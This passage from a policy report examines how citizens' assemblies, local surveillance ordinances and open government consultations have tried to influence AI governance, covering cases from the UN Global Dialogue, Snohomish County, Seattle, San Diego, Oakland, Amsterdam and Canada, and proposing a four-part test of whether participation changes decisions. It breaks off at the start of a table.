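No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had to respond to it. The organisers knew how to run deliberations but had little experience of climate negotiations. "We are governance people, not climate people," one of them told the evaluators. The question was also so broad that it produced broad answers, which negotiators could welcome without changing their text. For AI, asking when governments should stop the release of a model would at least give officials a specific recommendation to accept or reject.

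For the next attempt, the organisers' successor body, the Global Citizens' Assembly, worked with the government of Brazil, which hosted the COP30 climate conference in 2025. It chose 100 people by lottery and brought them together for more than 40 hours to discuss climate and food. According to the advance notice for the Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*, Brazil's presidency would launch a permanent assembly and invite it to report back to the following year's talks. This is a better position than in 2021, although negotiators would only have to listen to the report.

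Supporters have wanted this permanent assembly to take up AI since at least 2024, when Landemore and Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, argued for it in Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*. No date seems to be set yet. One obstacle is that each likely backer has a reason to wait for the others. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked the UN to commit clearly to engaging with such an assembly, partly because this would help raise money. In 2021 both funders and institutions became easier to persuade once members had started meeting, so an assembly on AI may have to begin before any institution has committed to engage with it.

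### The Paris and India summits

The French summit of February 2025 had the largest public exercise of the series so far, an open consultation on Make.org. Its final report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), describes the aim as making AI an opportunity for all while preventing abuse. Between September and November 2024, 11,661 people submitted 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, or about ten votes each.

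The voters were older than the population the organisers compared them with. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* shows that people aged 25 to 44 made up 29 per cent of that population but cast 18 per cent of the votes. The proposals were also too short to help a negotiator much. One was "AIs must help change the lives of the homeless", which 41 per cent supported and 26 per cent opposed.

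The Future Society, a non-profit that consulted more than 200 experts for the same project, said no global AI summit had involved so many people in its preparation. The summit's official statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens by listing government leaders, international organisations, civil society, companies and researchers as participants. The list does not include the people who voted online, and no passage of the statement is known to have come from their proposals.

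About 70 students met in person at a side event in Paris and drafted an action plan for fair and sustainable AI, according to Fondation ENS's *AI in the city*. Students are a narrow section of the public, regardless of how the organisers chose them.

At the summit, Missions Publiques, a French firm that runs public deliberations, and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford also launched a coalition to run a much larger exercise, which the firm's *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* calls a continuous global consultation. Democracy Without Borders reported that the coalition meant to combine local dialogues with a global Deliberative Poll in 2025 and 2026, reaching 10,000 people in over 100 countries. A poll of around 100 people per country could give a rough idea of how opinion differs between countries, which an assembly with one member from most of them cannot. In May 2026, however, Davies still described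 the poll as something the coalition was planning.

Efforts to widen participation at the India summit in February 2026 included a research symposium on participatory AI and a programme for organised groups from several sectors, which MAP-AI, a network for civil society groups, described in its submission to the UN. Neither was a mini-public. The symposium included research on why online consultation is not enough in much of the world. Many people whose work or schooling AI affects are not online, and organisers need local groups to reach them.

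### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical specialists, according to the United Nations. Its purpose is to exchange good practice and develop common approaches, so even a citizens' panel with a guaranteed slot on the agenda would be addressing a forum that does not make binding rules.

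The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The groups that the UN invites do not include citizens chosen by lot. CADE's account of the official summary mentions calls for "multistakeholder engagement", which normally means organised groups, but does not mention citizens' assemblies.

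Public participation was a common topic at the events around the Dialogue. On 8 July, for example, practitioners, funders and advocates met at the UN's Geneva headquarters to plan a role for citizens (Davies, 2026, *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*). These events mostly brought together people who work on participation, rather than the citizens they hope to include.

### The Citizens' Track

The 8 July meeting was part of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give public deliberation a regular place in international talks. The campaign grew out of the symposium in India and held its first meeting in March 2026, with more than 50 people, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and several organisations that are paid to run deliberations. Those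 organisations know the practical difficulties well, but they would also benefit if governments commissioned more deliberations.

In July the campaign launched a white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies and three colleagues. It asks governments and international bodies to create "docking points", which are agreed points in an official process where someone must hear and consider citizens' conclusions. It also asks funders to pay for local and global assemblies, and practitioners to share good briefing material. The paper says that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", but the 2021 assembly does not support such a strong claim, since the climate talks went on much as before.

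Davies made more modest requests in a submission to the UN in May. For the July session, he suggested an exhibition of earlier panels' conclusions, speaking slots for their participants, and video links through which citizens elsewhere could question the experts in Geneva. He also asked for the UN's scientific panel on AI to look into gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. For later sessions, he recommended that a global assembly contribute before officials fix the agenda, and that someone track what happened to its contributions and tell the participants. At the end of July, the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Switzerland will host the next AI summit the same year.

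Tracking the results is the most valuable of these proposals because it would show outsiders whether anyone had used the results. An exhibition costs the UN almost nothing, and officials can ignore it.

Since July, the campaign's practical work has mostly been on community assemblies, which are organised by local groups. Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, distinguishes these from formal citizens' assemblies and from shorter "community conversations", which last up to three hours and are open to whoever turns up. After workshops online and in two American cities in September, the organisers planned to write a toolkit for community assemblies in October (CSPO, *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

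Davies's best evidence for this approach comes from English schools. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned Connected by Data to produce a kit for teachers to lead classroom discussions of generative AI. More than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and many stressed that their relationship with teachers was important. Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. If so, it was probably mainly because the department had asked for the students' views and set the standards itself. A village assembly that sends its conclusions to a UN forum has neither advantage, though it may still help the village decide how its own school or clinic should use AI.

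### The appearance of world consent

The promotional videos for the 2021 assembly called it "a snapshot of the human family", and its stated vision was to give everyone a seat at the global governance table. This language invites the objection that a global panel can make decisions seem to have the world's approval when most people had no part in them. Almost nobody outside the panel will have heard of it, let alone authorised it. The organisers' backgrounds add to the problem. About 85 per cent of members came from what the evaluators call the majority world, broadly the poorer countries, but 60 per cent of the central organising group came from richer ones. A community host in South Asia said that the term "citizens' assembly" itself came from the global north.

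The danger is greater at the UN than it would be in one country. If an Irish assembly gives bad advice, parliament can reject it, and voters can remove a parliament that follows it. At the UN, many of the governments that receive the advice did not win a free election. They might find a panel's approval useful because they have no better evidence of public consent. Panel members from these countries may also have been careful about what they said.

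The political theorist John Dryzek, who helped develop the idea of a global assembly, argues in a foreword to the evaluation that critics should compare the assembly with existing alternatives as well as with an ideal. He describes the UN's public consultations on its 2015 development goals as haphazard and largely without consequence, and points out that groups from richer countries dominate global civil society. The Geneva attendance figures support this argument. More than 1,000 organisations represented companies and campaign groups, and within a month five civil society coalitions had published joint recommendations (Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026)). People affected by AI, such as a farmer whose bank has started using it to refuse loans, may belong to none of these groups and may never have voted in a free election.

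Dryzek's reply is a good reason to listen to a global panel, but it does not mean that the panel's conclusions amount to consent. Organisers would lose little by dropping phrases that suggest otherwise. They could present the conclusions as evidence of what 100 varied people thought after hearing particular experts, and publish the panel's disagreements and recruitment method alongside them.

Governments can still quote a panel when it agrees with them and ignore it otherwise. To prevent this, the officials who run the New York session would have to promise, before any panel meets, to respond publicly to each of its recommendations.

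## Local oversight of algorithms and surveillance

A county council decides which software its staff may use, and it can change the rules by majority vote. Citizens who advise the council do not have to persuade a foreign government or a company, so it is easier to see whether the council followed their advice.

### Snohomish County's civic assembly

In spring 2026 Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 people and lies north of Seattle, held a "civic assembly" (an American name for a citizens' assembly) on how its government should use AI. The organiser was Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, a non-profit that promotes public participation. The League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes it as the first American assembly of this kind on AI policy.

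The subject came from local journalism. In August 2025 two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, obtained dozens of ChatGPT logs from Everett and Bellingham through a records request (Sanford, 2025, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*). City staff had used the chatbot to soften a letter written in the mayor's voice, summarise court cases and digest large batches of public comment (Cascade PBS and KNKX, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). In January KNKX reported that a Bellingham employee had prompted an AI tool to favour one supplier over another in its answers about a software contract. The city awarded the contract for $2.7 million, $1 million more than the losing bid.

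The county council had voted 3–1 for an assembly in July 2025, before any of these reports appeared, according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in The Herald, a local newspaper. The reports therefore probably influenced the choice of subject more than the decision to hold an assembly. Councillors Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, suggested AI as the subject. Nehring thought people would arrive with fewer fixed opinions about it than about most political issues.

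Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses. To reach people without a permanent address, it also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers. It then used software to draw a group of 40 people that matched the county's population. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours.

Some accounts give the assembly 40 members and others 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains that the organisers selected 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a think tank announcement, says that 40 residents deliberated over three weekends, but its figure of "more than 1,000 hours" fits 29 people better, since 40 would have put in about 1,600. The 11 people lost were more than a quarter of those selected. If they resembled the people who drop out of other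 North American assemblies, the final group had too few young people and people with little education, even if the original 40 were representative.

Members spent the first weekend in early May with experts, including AI researchers from the University of Washington, a law professor and a former prime minister of Norway. The speakers also included Al Hleileh, the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, and a city councillor who also works for Dell. In Barrett and Greene's article, Hleileh later praised the members' searching questions. Civic Marketplace supported that article, so it is not an independent review. The Federation for Innovation in Democracy, which specialises in civic assemblies, was due to evaluate the process separately.

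Members weighed the options in small groups on the second weekend and wrote their recommendations on 6 and 7 June. They had no template and no list of proposals to rate. They edited drafts on monitors at their tables, then voted anonymously while a large screen showed the count. A proposal needed more than 80 per cent of the vote to pass, or at least 24 votes if all 29 members took part. Members passed 35 of the more than 50 proposals.

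The only unanimous principle was that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution, after considering the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability. This is hard to disagree with, but the department that wants the tool will usually decide whether it is best. The council could give the principle some force by requiring departments to publish a comparison with an option that does not use AI.

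Other recommendations are closer to rules that a council could adopt as written:

- If an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee must check it by hand and offer a way to appeal.
- The county must tell residents at once, in plain language or an obvious banner, when they are communicating with an AI system.
- The county must audit AI systems for accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency, and audit riskier ones on a different schedule from safer ones.

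Members also proposed an advisory board on AI, according to *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026). Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, called the recommendations "pretty implementable" because they did not include measures such as a new department or a ban on data centres. This helps if the aim is to get rules passed. As in the Irish health jury, the 80 per cent threshold made more drastic proposals unlikely to pass.

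The council received the report on 8 July (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*) and publicly recognised the members' work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors were to consider turning the proposals into law (Sanford, 2026, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*). No ordinance is known to have followed by early December. Drafting and public hearings could reasonably take five months, but the promise went beyond legislation. The Herald expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt, which it would not, and why. Publishing such a list would take far less time than passing an ordinance, and would let the 29 members see what their three weekends had achieved.

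### How a surveillance ordinance works

Snohomish County asked its residents once. Several American cities have instead passed surveillance ordinances, local laws that require a public review whenever a city department wants to use technology to watch or track people. The details vary, but the usual steps are:

1. The department publishes an impact report on what the technology does, along with rules for its use.
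2. Residents comment at a public meeting, and in many cities an advisory board reviews the report.
3. The elected council votes. Without its approval, the department may not buy the technology or go on using it.
4. The department reports every year on how it used the technology, and the council can reconsider.

A Seattle council bill also requires the city's chief technology officer to respond to the advisory group's recommendations before the council votes.

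These laws cover much of the AI that local police use. An automated licence-plate reader, for example, photographs passing cars, and software turns each image into a plate number that police can search by time and place. A review of the camera alone can miss the more important part, the software, because a later update may let police use the images in ways nobody discussed at the hearing. In 2024 a San Diego councillor, Sean Elo-Rivera, opposed changes to the city's ordinance partly because he worried about "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved" (KPBS (2024)).

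### Seattle, San Diego and Oakland

Seattle passed its surveillance ordinance in 2017. The city sorted the surveillance technology it already owned into five groups, and the council approved all five, according to the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*. At one meeting in February 2023, the council unanimously approved six police technologies, and residents complained that it had ignored their concerns (Oron (2023), *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*).

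Many products never reach a hearing. In Seattle, city staff decide whether a technology needs a new impact report, and that decision determines whether residents get a say. The city's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) lists one technology that needed a new report and 13 that fell under an existing report or an exemption, though some of the 13 may well have been routine.

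The reviews may have had an effect even though every proposal was approved, because a department may drop an unpopular plan before the vote. Seattle gave up automated gunshot detection after what the ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group that had campaigned against it, called "vigorous opposition". But the city went ahead with street cameras and a real-time crime centre, which combines video and other data for police. Its advisory body, the Community Surveillance Working Group, had not supported a trial of either, according to The Urbanist. The council approved the trial in autumn 2024 and voted 7–2 to add more cameras a year later (KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*).

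The number of police vehicles with plate readers rose from 11 to 360 in 2024, The Urbanist reported. In March 2026 a new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused all the readers until the city's policies matched new state rules, and also paused the extra cameras, according to the Everett Post. Her order restricted the technology more than the working group's advice had.

San Diego's ordinance, as written, was stricter. It gave city departments a year to get approval for every surveillance technology they already used or stop using it. More than 300 technologies needed a review, according to StateScoop, and the council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026. By early 2024 only one, a network of police cameras and plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months (San Diego Union-Tribune (2024)). City officials blamed the delays on the law's wording, while its supporters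 blamed the city, which had not produced a full list of its technologies or filled a long-vacant seat on the Privacy Advisory Board, the volunteer body that reviews them.

Both explanations are plausible, and a law that applies the same rules to a car-park camera as to a phone tracker will overwhelm any volunteer board. The council's amendments in 2024 exempted security cameras at public facilities, which seems a sensible way to reduce the board's workload. Courthouse News reported that they also exempted city staff on federal task forces and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can use. Those exemptions are harder to defend as a way to save time, because data sharing with federal agencies is one of the things residents most want checked.

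In late 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the council to stop using license plate readers until the police had made a series of changes. It also said that the police and their supplier, Flock Safety, were breaking the ordinance. A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice (10News).

In December the full council approved policies for all 54 police surveillance technologies, 52 of them unanimously, after nearly six hours of comment and debate (KPBS, *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*, 2025). That averages less than seven minutes per technology. The policy on plate readers passed 5–3 (Figueroa, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*, 2025).

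Police did agree to accept or consider most of the board's dozens of recommendations, and their chief said they had expanded audits and tightened the rules on sharing data, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). "Accept or consider" could cover almost anything, so the next annual reports will be better evidence of what changed. In April 2026 the board decided to report on plate readers separately from the other 53 technologies, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). Separate reporting should at least keep the plate reader controversy from taking up the time needed for the other technologies.

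Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one at-large and one for the mayor. Two were empty in September 2025, according to its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). That autumn the commission voted 4–2 against a new contract with Flock, partly over how the company would share data (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). Two commissioners, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards. They blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the council and the commission, according to Local News Matters.

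In November, more than 100 people signed up to speak at an Oakland City Council committee meeting, most of them against a plate-reader contract with Flock Safety, and the committee split 2–2 (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). A month later, the full council approved a two-year, $2 million contract by 7 votes to 1 (Hoodline, *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns*, 2025). The commission still reviews the police's annual reports on plate readers.

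Audits have sometimes exposed problems that reviews before purchase could not. In July 2025 police in Berkeley, next to Oakland, found that outside agencies had searched the city's plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration and border agencies. The City of Berkeley (2026) also describes a police chief elsewhere who switched off all 30 of a city's cameras in February 2026 after losing confidence in Flock. Three weeks later, that city's council voted unanimously to end the contract. Search records can confirm a leak that a board could only warn about before the purchase, which makes the warning much harder for a council to dismiss. Advisory boards should therefore press for direct access to those records, even if that leaves less time for impact reports.

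### Two European systems that did not survive testing

In 2019, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham in England, and the region's elected police commissioner set up an ethics committee. Its appointed members review the force's data projects, often during development, and publish their advice. In 2020 the committee considered a system meant to predict who would commit gun or knife violence. The developers had found a coding error, and the system was far less accurate than they had believed. Wired reported that year that the committee had unanimously rejected it, and the police did not deploy it. The committee could only advise, but the force would have struggled to justify overruling it to use a system that did not work.

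Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for staff to investigate for possible error or fraud. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described how the city had tried to do this responsibly, by testing the model for bias and consulting widely. The Participation Council, a consulted body whose members include benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project itself for treating people who asked for help as suspects.

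The city adjusted the model to reduce bias against applicants with a migrant background and tried it on real applications in 2023. During the trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was also no better than human caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Amsterdam's officials deserve credit for running a trial that Smart Check could fail and then acting on the result. But the trial did not address the Participation Council's objection, which would have applied equally to an accurate and unbiased model. If Smart Check had worked, the city would probably have kept it despite the objection.

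### Who could stop a system

None of these bodies had the power to stop a system.

| Body | How people become members | What it wanted | What happened | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County assembly | By lot | Conditions on the county's use of AI | No ordinance known so far | County council |
| Seattle working group | Appointed | No trial of cameras or crime-centre software | Council approved both; mayor later paused extra cameras | Council or mayor |
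| San Diego board | Appointed | No plate readers until police made changes | Readers stayed; police promised some changes | Council |
| Oakland commission | Appointed to district, at-large and mayoral seats | No new plate-reader contract | Council approved it | Council |
| West Midlands committee | Appointed | Rejection of a violence-prediction system | Police did not use it | Police |
| Amsterdam Participation Council | Seats for benefit recipients and advocates | No Smart Check | City ran a trial, then dropped it | City government |

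Only the Snohomish assembly was a mini-public. Appointed boards and Greater Manchester's volunteer panel have the practical advantage that their members stay long enough to learn how a department works and to compare this year's report with last year's. The Snohomish assembly ended in June, and unless the council creates the advisory board its members asked for, nobody is responsible for checking what happens to their recommendations.

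However, the people who appoint a board can weaken it by leaving seats empty, and councillors can dismiss its members as privacy enthusiasts who do not speak for most residents. They could not say that so easily about a group drawn by lot. Such a group still might not have changed any votes in Oakland or San Diego, where councillors also had to consider crime and the wishes of their police.

A lottery is also a poor way to find people like the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council. A random group of 40 might include only one or two people on welfare, who would have to explain to everyone else what an investigation feels like. A city would do better to consult people directly about systems aimed at their group, and to use a lottery for questions that affect everyone, such as whether police should record every passing car.

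San Diego's original deadline came closest to giving residents real power. It would have required departments to stop using any system the council had not approved in time, whereas most procedures leave a system in use until critics win a vote against it. Delay would therefore have hurt the departments instead of the critics. The council extended the deadline before it could take effect. A city that wanted to try the rule again could apply it only to a few high-risk systems, such as plate readers and software that decides on benefits, and exempt car-park cameras.

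## Open government consultations, and how to tell influence from legitimation

National governments seldom hold citizens' assemblies on AI. They far more often use open consultations, which are cheap and can bring in thousands of replies within a month. Officials choose the questions, collect answers through a website or by email, sort them, usually publish a summary, and then write the policy. Unless they explain what they did with the answers, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the answers influenced the policy.

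US law gives some commenters leverage. Since 1946 federal agencies have had to publish most proposed rules and let the public comment before the rules take effect, and opponents can challenge the final version in court. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies that receive thousands of comments, many of them copies of one letter, give priority to sophisticated parties whose objections could lead to a lawsuit. Ordinary people often don't know the proposed rule exists. Even well-organised commenters on a national AI strategy usually have no legal remedy if a government ignores them, because a strategy is not a rule.

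Comments can still give officials information they lack. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 potential American regulations and extracted the evidence that commenters cited. Every type of commenter cited its own work, though a small cluster of organisations produced over half of these self-citations. A regulator can check a study no matter who submits it. But someone with no study to cite, such as a claimant whose benefits were stopped by a computer, can offer only experience, and officials looking for evidence may give that less weight.

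### Three governments compared

In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno compared AI consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They listed everyone who responded and grouped them by how they described themselves. Then they looked at how each government publicised its consultation, what background material it offered and whether it showed any sign of using the replies.

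| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Time to respond | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Share from individuals | 36% of the 447 published | 74% | 1%; most respondents were academics |
| What followed | Government response after five months | Report with no account of how comments affected it | Final roadmap after six days, largely unchanged |

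The Colombian share is uncertain, because the form made it hard to separate people from the organisations they worked for.

None of the three governments made much effort to reach people who do not already follow AI policy. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more, holding a town hall for 345 people and a series of smaller meetings. Australians may also have been keener to respond because, during the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automation to reclaim welfare payments.

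Aaronson and Moreno placed all three governments at the same point on a scale of public participation, judging that each had acknowledged comments without being responsive to them. This seems harsh on Australia, whose government matched concerns to planned actions and replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also set up an advisory group after respondents asked for specialist oversight. However, the group was temporary and made up of experts, so the public gained no continuing role.

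A consultation that gets few responses can still be useful, because a single comment can improve a policy by pointing out an error, even one that nobody else noticed. A low number is a problem when a government presents the responses as public opinion, and so is a high number if the people who responded are not typical of the public.

### The American AI Action Plan

The White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in February and March 2025. It had already decided that the plan should sustain American "dominance" in AI and avoid burdening companies unnecessarily. The official page lists 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and irrelevant submissions (NITRD). About 755 came from organisations and academics and more than 9,000 from individuals, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

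Nearly all the individuals were worried that AI companies were infringing copyright when they trained their models. This probably reflects how well artists and writers had mobilised, since few opinion polls find copyright at the top of the public's concerns about AI. Concern about copyright was still the clearest message in the consultation, but the 28-page plan published in July did not mention it. The plan also did not propose a federal privacy law or firm limits on high-risk uses, which many organisations had requested.

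Other requests did appear in the plan, including more AI education, a stronger electricity grid and cooperation between government and industry. On education, the plan cited executive orders that President Trump had signed in April 2025, a month after the comment period closed. The comments could have influenced those orders, but IAPP gives no evidence that they did. The plan also gave high priority to eliminating "woke AI", though only a few organisations had stressed the subject.

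### Canada's 30-day "sprint"

Canada's consultation on its next AI strategy ran throughout October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the responsible ministry's summary, reports over 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions. Individuals made up 83 per cent of participants. Only three questions were listed under safe AI and public trust, and another three under security. One of the others asked what support would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium".

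The incomplete figures suggest that the participants were not very representative of Canada's population. Of the 3,146 who answered the age question, 4 per cent were between 18 and 24. Quebec has more than a fifth of the country's people but accounted for under 8 per cent of the participants who gave their organisation's location.

The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed 28 experts to a task force, which critics thought was too close to industry. In an open letter, 41 organisations and more than 120 individuals asked the government to make the task force more representative and extend the public deadline to February 2026, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). The government did not extend it. Critics boycotted the consultation and set up their own.

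Their People's Consultation on AI opened in January 2026. It asked "whether–and how" Canada should adopt AI (BCCLA's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI Today* (2026)), whereas the government's questions took adoption for granted. Organisers supplied discussion guides so that neighbours or colleagues could write a submission together. They received 65 submissions and sent them to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March (Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026)). Twelve came from local discussions, according to a mailing-list post by Marita (2026), who took part in one. One group proposed taxing corporations that benefit from adopting AI.

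In a covering letter, the human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo told ministers that these views had been missing from the official consultation, partly because groups lacked time and staff and partly out of protest. The boycott kept some of the government's best-organised critics out of the official data, and ministers could easily overlook 65 submissions they had not asked for. But if the critics had taken part, the government could have counted them among the participants in its "largest public consultation".

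### Summaries written with AI

ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and took some of its summary directly from their output. Staff checked the work at several stages and aimed for at least 90 per cent of answers in the right category, a target that would allow up to about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers to be in the wrong one. All four companies had a commercial interest in the strategy, and Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. This does not show that the models slanted the results, but it is a good reason to let outsiders check the method, which the ministry called unbiased.

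They could check only part of it. In BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost objected that the ministry had not disclosed the prompts, the criteria for each category or the procedure for human review. Without these, nobody can repeat the analysis. The law professor Teresa Scassa told meadowlakeNOW that finding themes and spotting letter-writing campaigns were valid uses of AI. She also credited the ministry for publishing the raw answers along with the summary.

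*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), by another law professor, compared the ministry's account of the task force's 32 reports with AI summaries Geist had generated. The experts disagreed about how soon and how broadly to regulate, but the ministry presented trust as a goal everyone shared. Geist's comparison relied on the same kind of tool he was criticising, and it did not cover the public's answers.

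In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa noticed something similar in the part of the summary about the public. The body of the summary records demands for strict regulation and penalties, but its conclusion reports "general consensus" on standards, audits and AI literacy, which she thought rather convenient for the government. She also pointed out that officials can smooth over disagreement without AI. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to do this by default, which makes it harder to detect.

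The summary gave no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords in the raw answers and found economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and harms in 34.6 per cent. The method is crude because a person who wrote that ethics rules would damage growth would count towards both, but it gave readers a rough idea of the balance. The minister's office did not explain how the ministry had weighted the answers.

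ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* came out in June 2026. In his foreword, Solomon wrote that it "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". It promises modern privacy and online safety laws, which fits what respondents wanted. It also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034, although respondents had urged caution. According to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026), the strategy does not contain the word "copyright", despite calls in the consultation for creators to have a right of consent and fair payment.

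### A test of influence

Solomon's sentence is hard to prove or disprove, because a strategy with dozens of commitments will match something that 11,300 people wrote. A stricter test has four parts:

1. **A promise beforehand.** Before the exercise starts, the authority undertakes to respond to the results.
2. **A point-by-point reply.** It states in writing which recommendations it accepts or rejects, and why.
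3. **A traceable change.** Someone can point to a passage, rule or product feature that follows from a recommendation.
4. **Evidence that the change was not already planned.** An earlier draft, for example, shows that the authority had intended something else.

The third and fourth parts establish influence. An authority could satisfy the first two without changing anything, but it would at least have to defend that choice in public. That would have some value for the people who answer consultations, few of whom expect to have much influence. *Lost in Translation* quotes an OECD finding that only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation.

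A ministry that receives 11,300 submissions can answer each distinct argument, even if it cannot reply to each submission separately. A working group on frontier AI in California came fairly close to doing this. It published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises them and explains how the group used them. It does not link comments to named respondents, so people had to recognise their own points.

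Publishing a draft first is also the easiest way to meet the fourth part, since anyone can compare it with the final version. That comparison showed how little Colombia's roadmap had changed. Without a draft, it can be very hard to tell whether outside input changed the decision. For example, West Midlands Police did not use a violence-prediction system that its ethics committee had rejected, but the system worked so badly that the force might have dropped it anyway.

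A consultation can fail the test without being used for legitimation. An authority may waste people's time by asking for opinions and ignoring them, but never claim their approval. The White House said the comments it published reflected Americans' "deep interest" in AI (White House (2025)), which doesn't imply that they consented. Canada's minister went further by presenting the strategy as what Canadians had asked for, so he should be able to name the parts that would have been different without their input.

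### Why counting adopted recommendations misleads

Authorities prefer a simpler measure, the share of recommendations they have adopted. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows that this figure can mean little. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries that write regulations. They gave him 149 proposals in June 2020. He rejected three within days, and parliament passed a climate law the following year.

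Ministers said they had taken up most of the proposals, wholly or in part. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about a tenth had been taken up unchanged. At a meeting a month earlier, the members had given the government's handling of their work an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

These verdicts differ mainly in how they treat proposals that the government weakened. The convention proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which let flights continue on most of those routes. Ministers could count the proposal as adopted, although members could fairly say it had been refused.

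A count also gives a publicity campaign the same weight as a tax. If a government accepts eight cheap recommendations and rejects the two that would cost companies money, it can report 80 per cent adoption. Merging recommendations changes the result too. The Paris city assembly's bill on homelessness had 20 measures, developed from 43 ideas. Paris could claim to have adopted all 20, while a critic counting from the original 43 could put the figure below half. Claudia Chwalisz's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes the city's commitment to review progress after a year, which is more useful than either figure because it covers whether officials carried out the measures.

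Organisers could avoid part of the problem by having members mark their most important recommendations before handing over the report. Macron could not sensibly guarantee to pass on proposals he had not seen, but he could have guaranteed a reasoned answer to each one, which suggests that authorities should offer that instead.

### The test applied to AI

The table applies the four parts to the main exercises on AI. Where an entry is "None known", a reply or change may exist but have gone unnoticed. The table omits the Swiss, Belgian and Irish panels because they have no known reply or traceable change.

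| Exercise | Promise beforehand | Point-by-point reply | Traceable change | Not already planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
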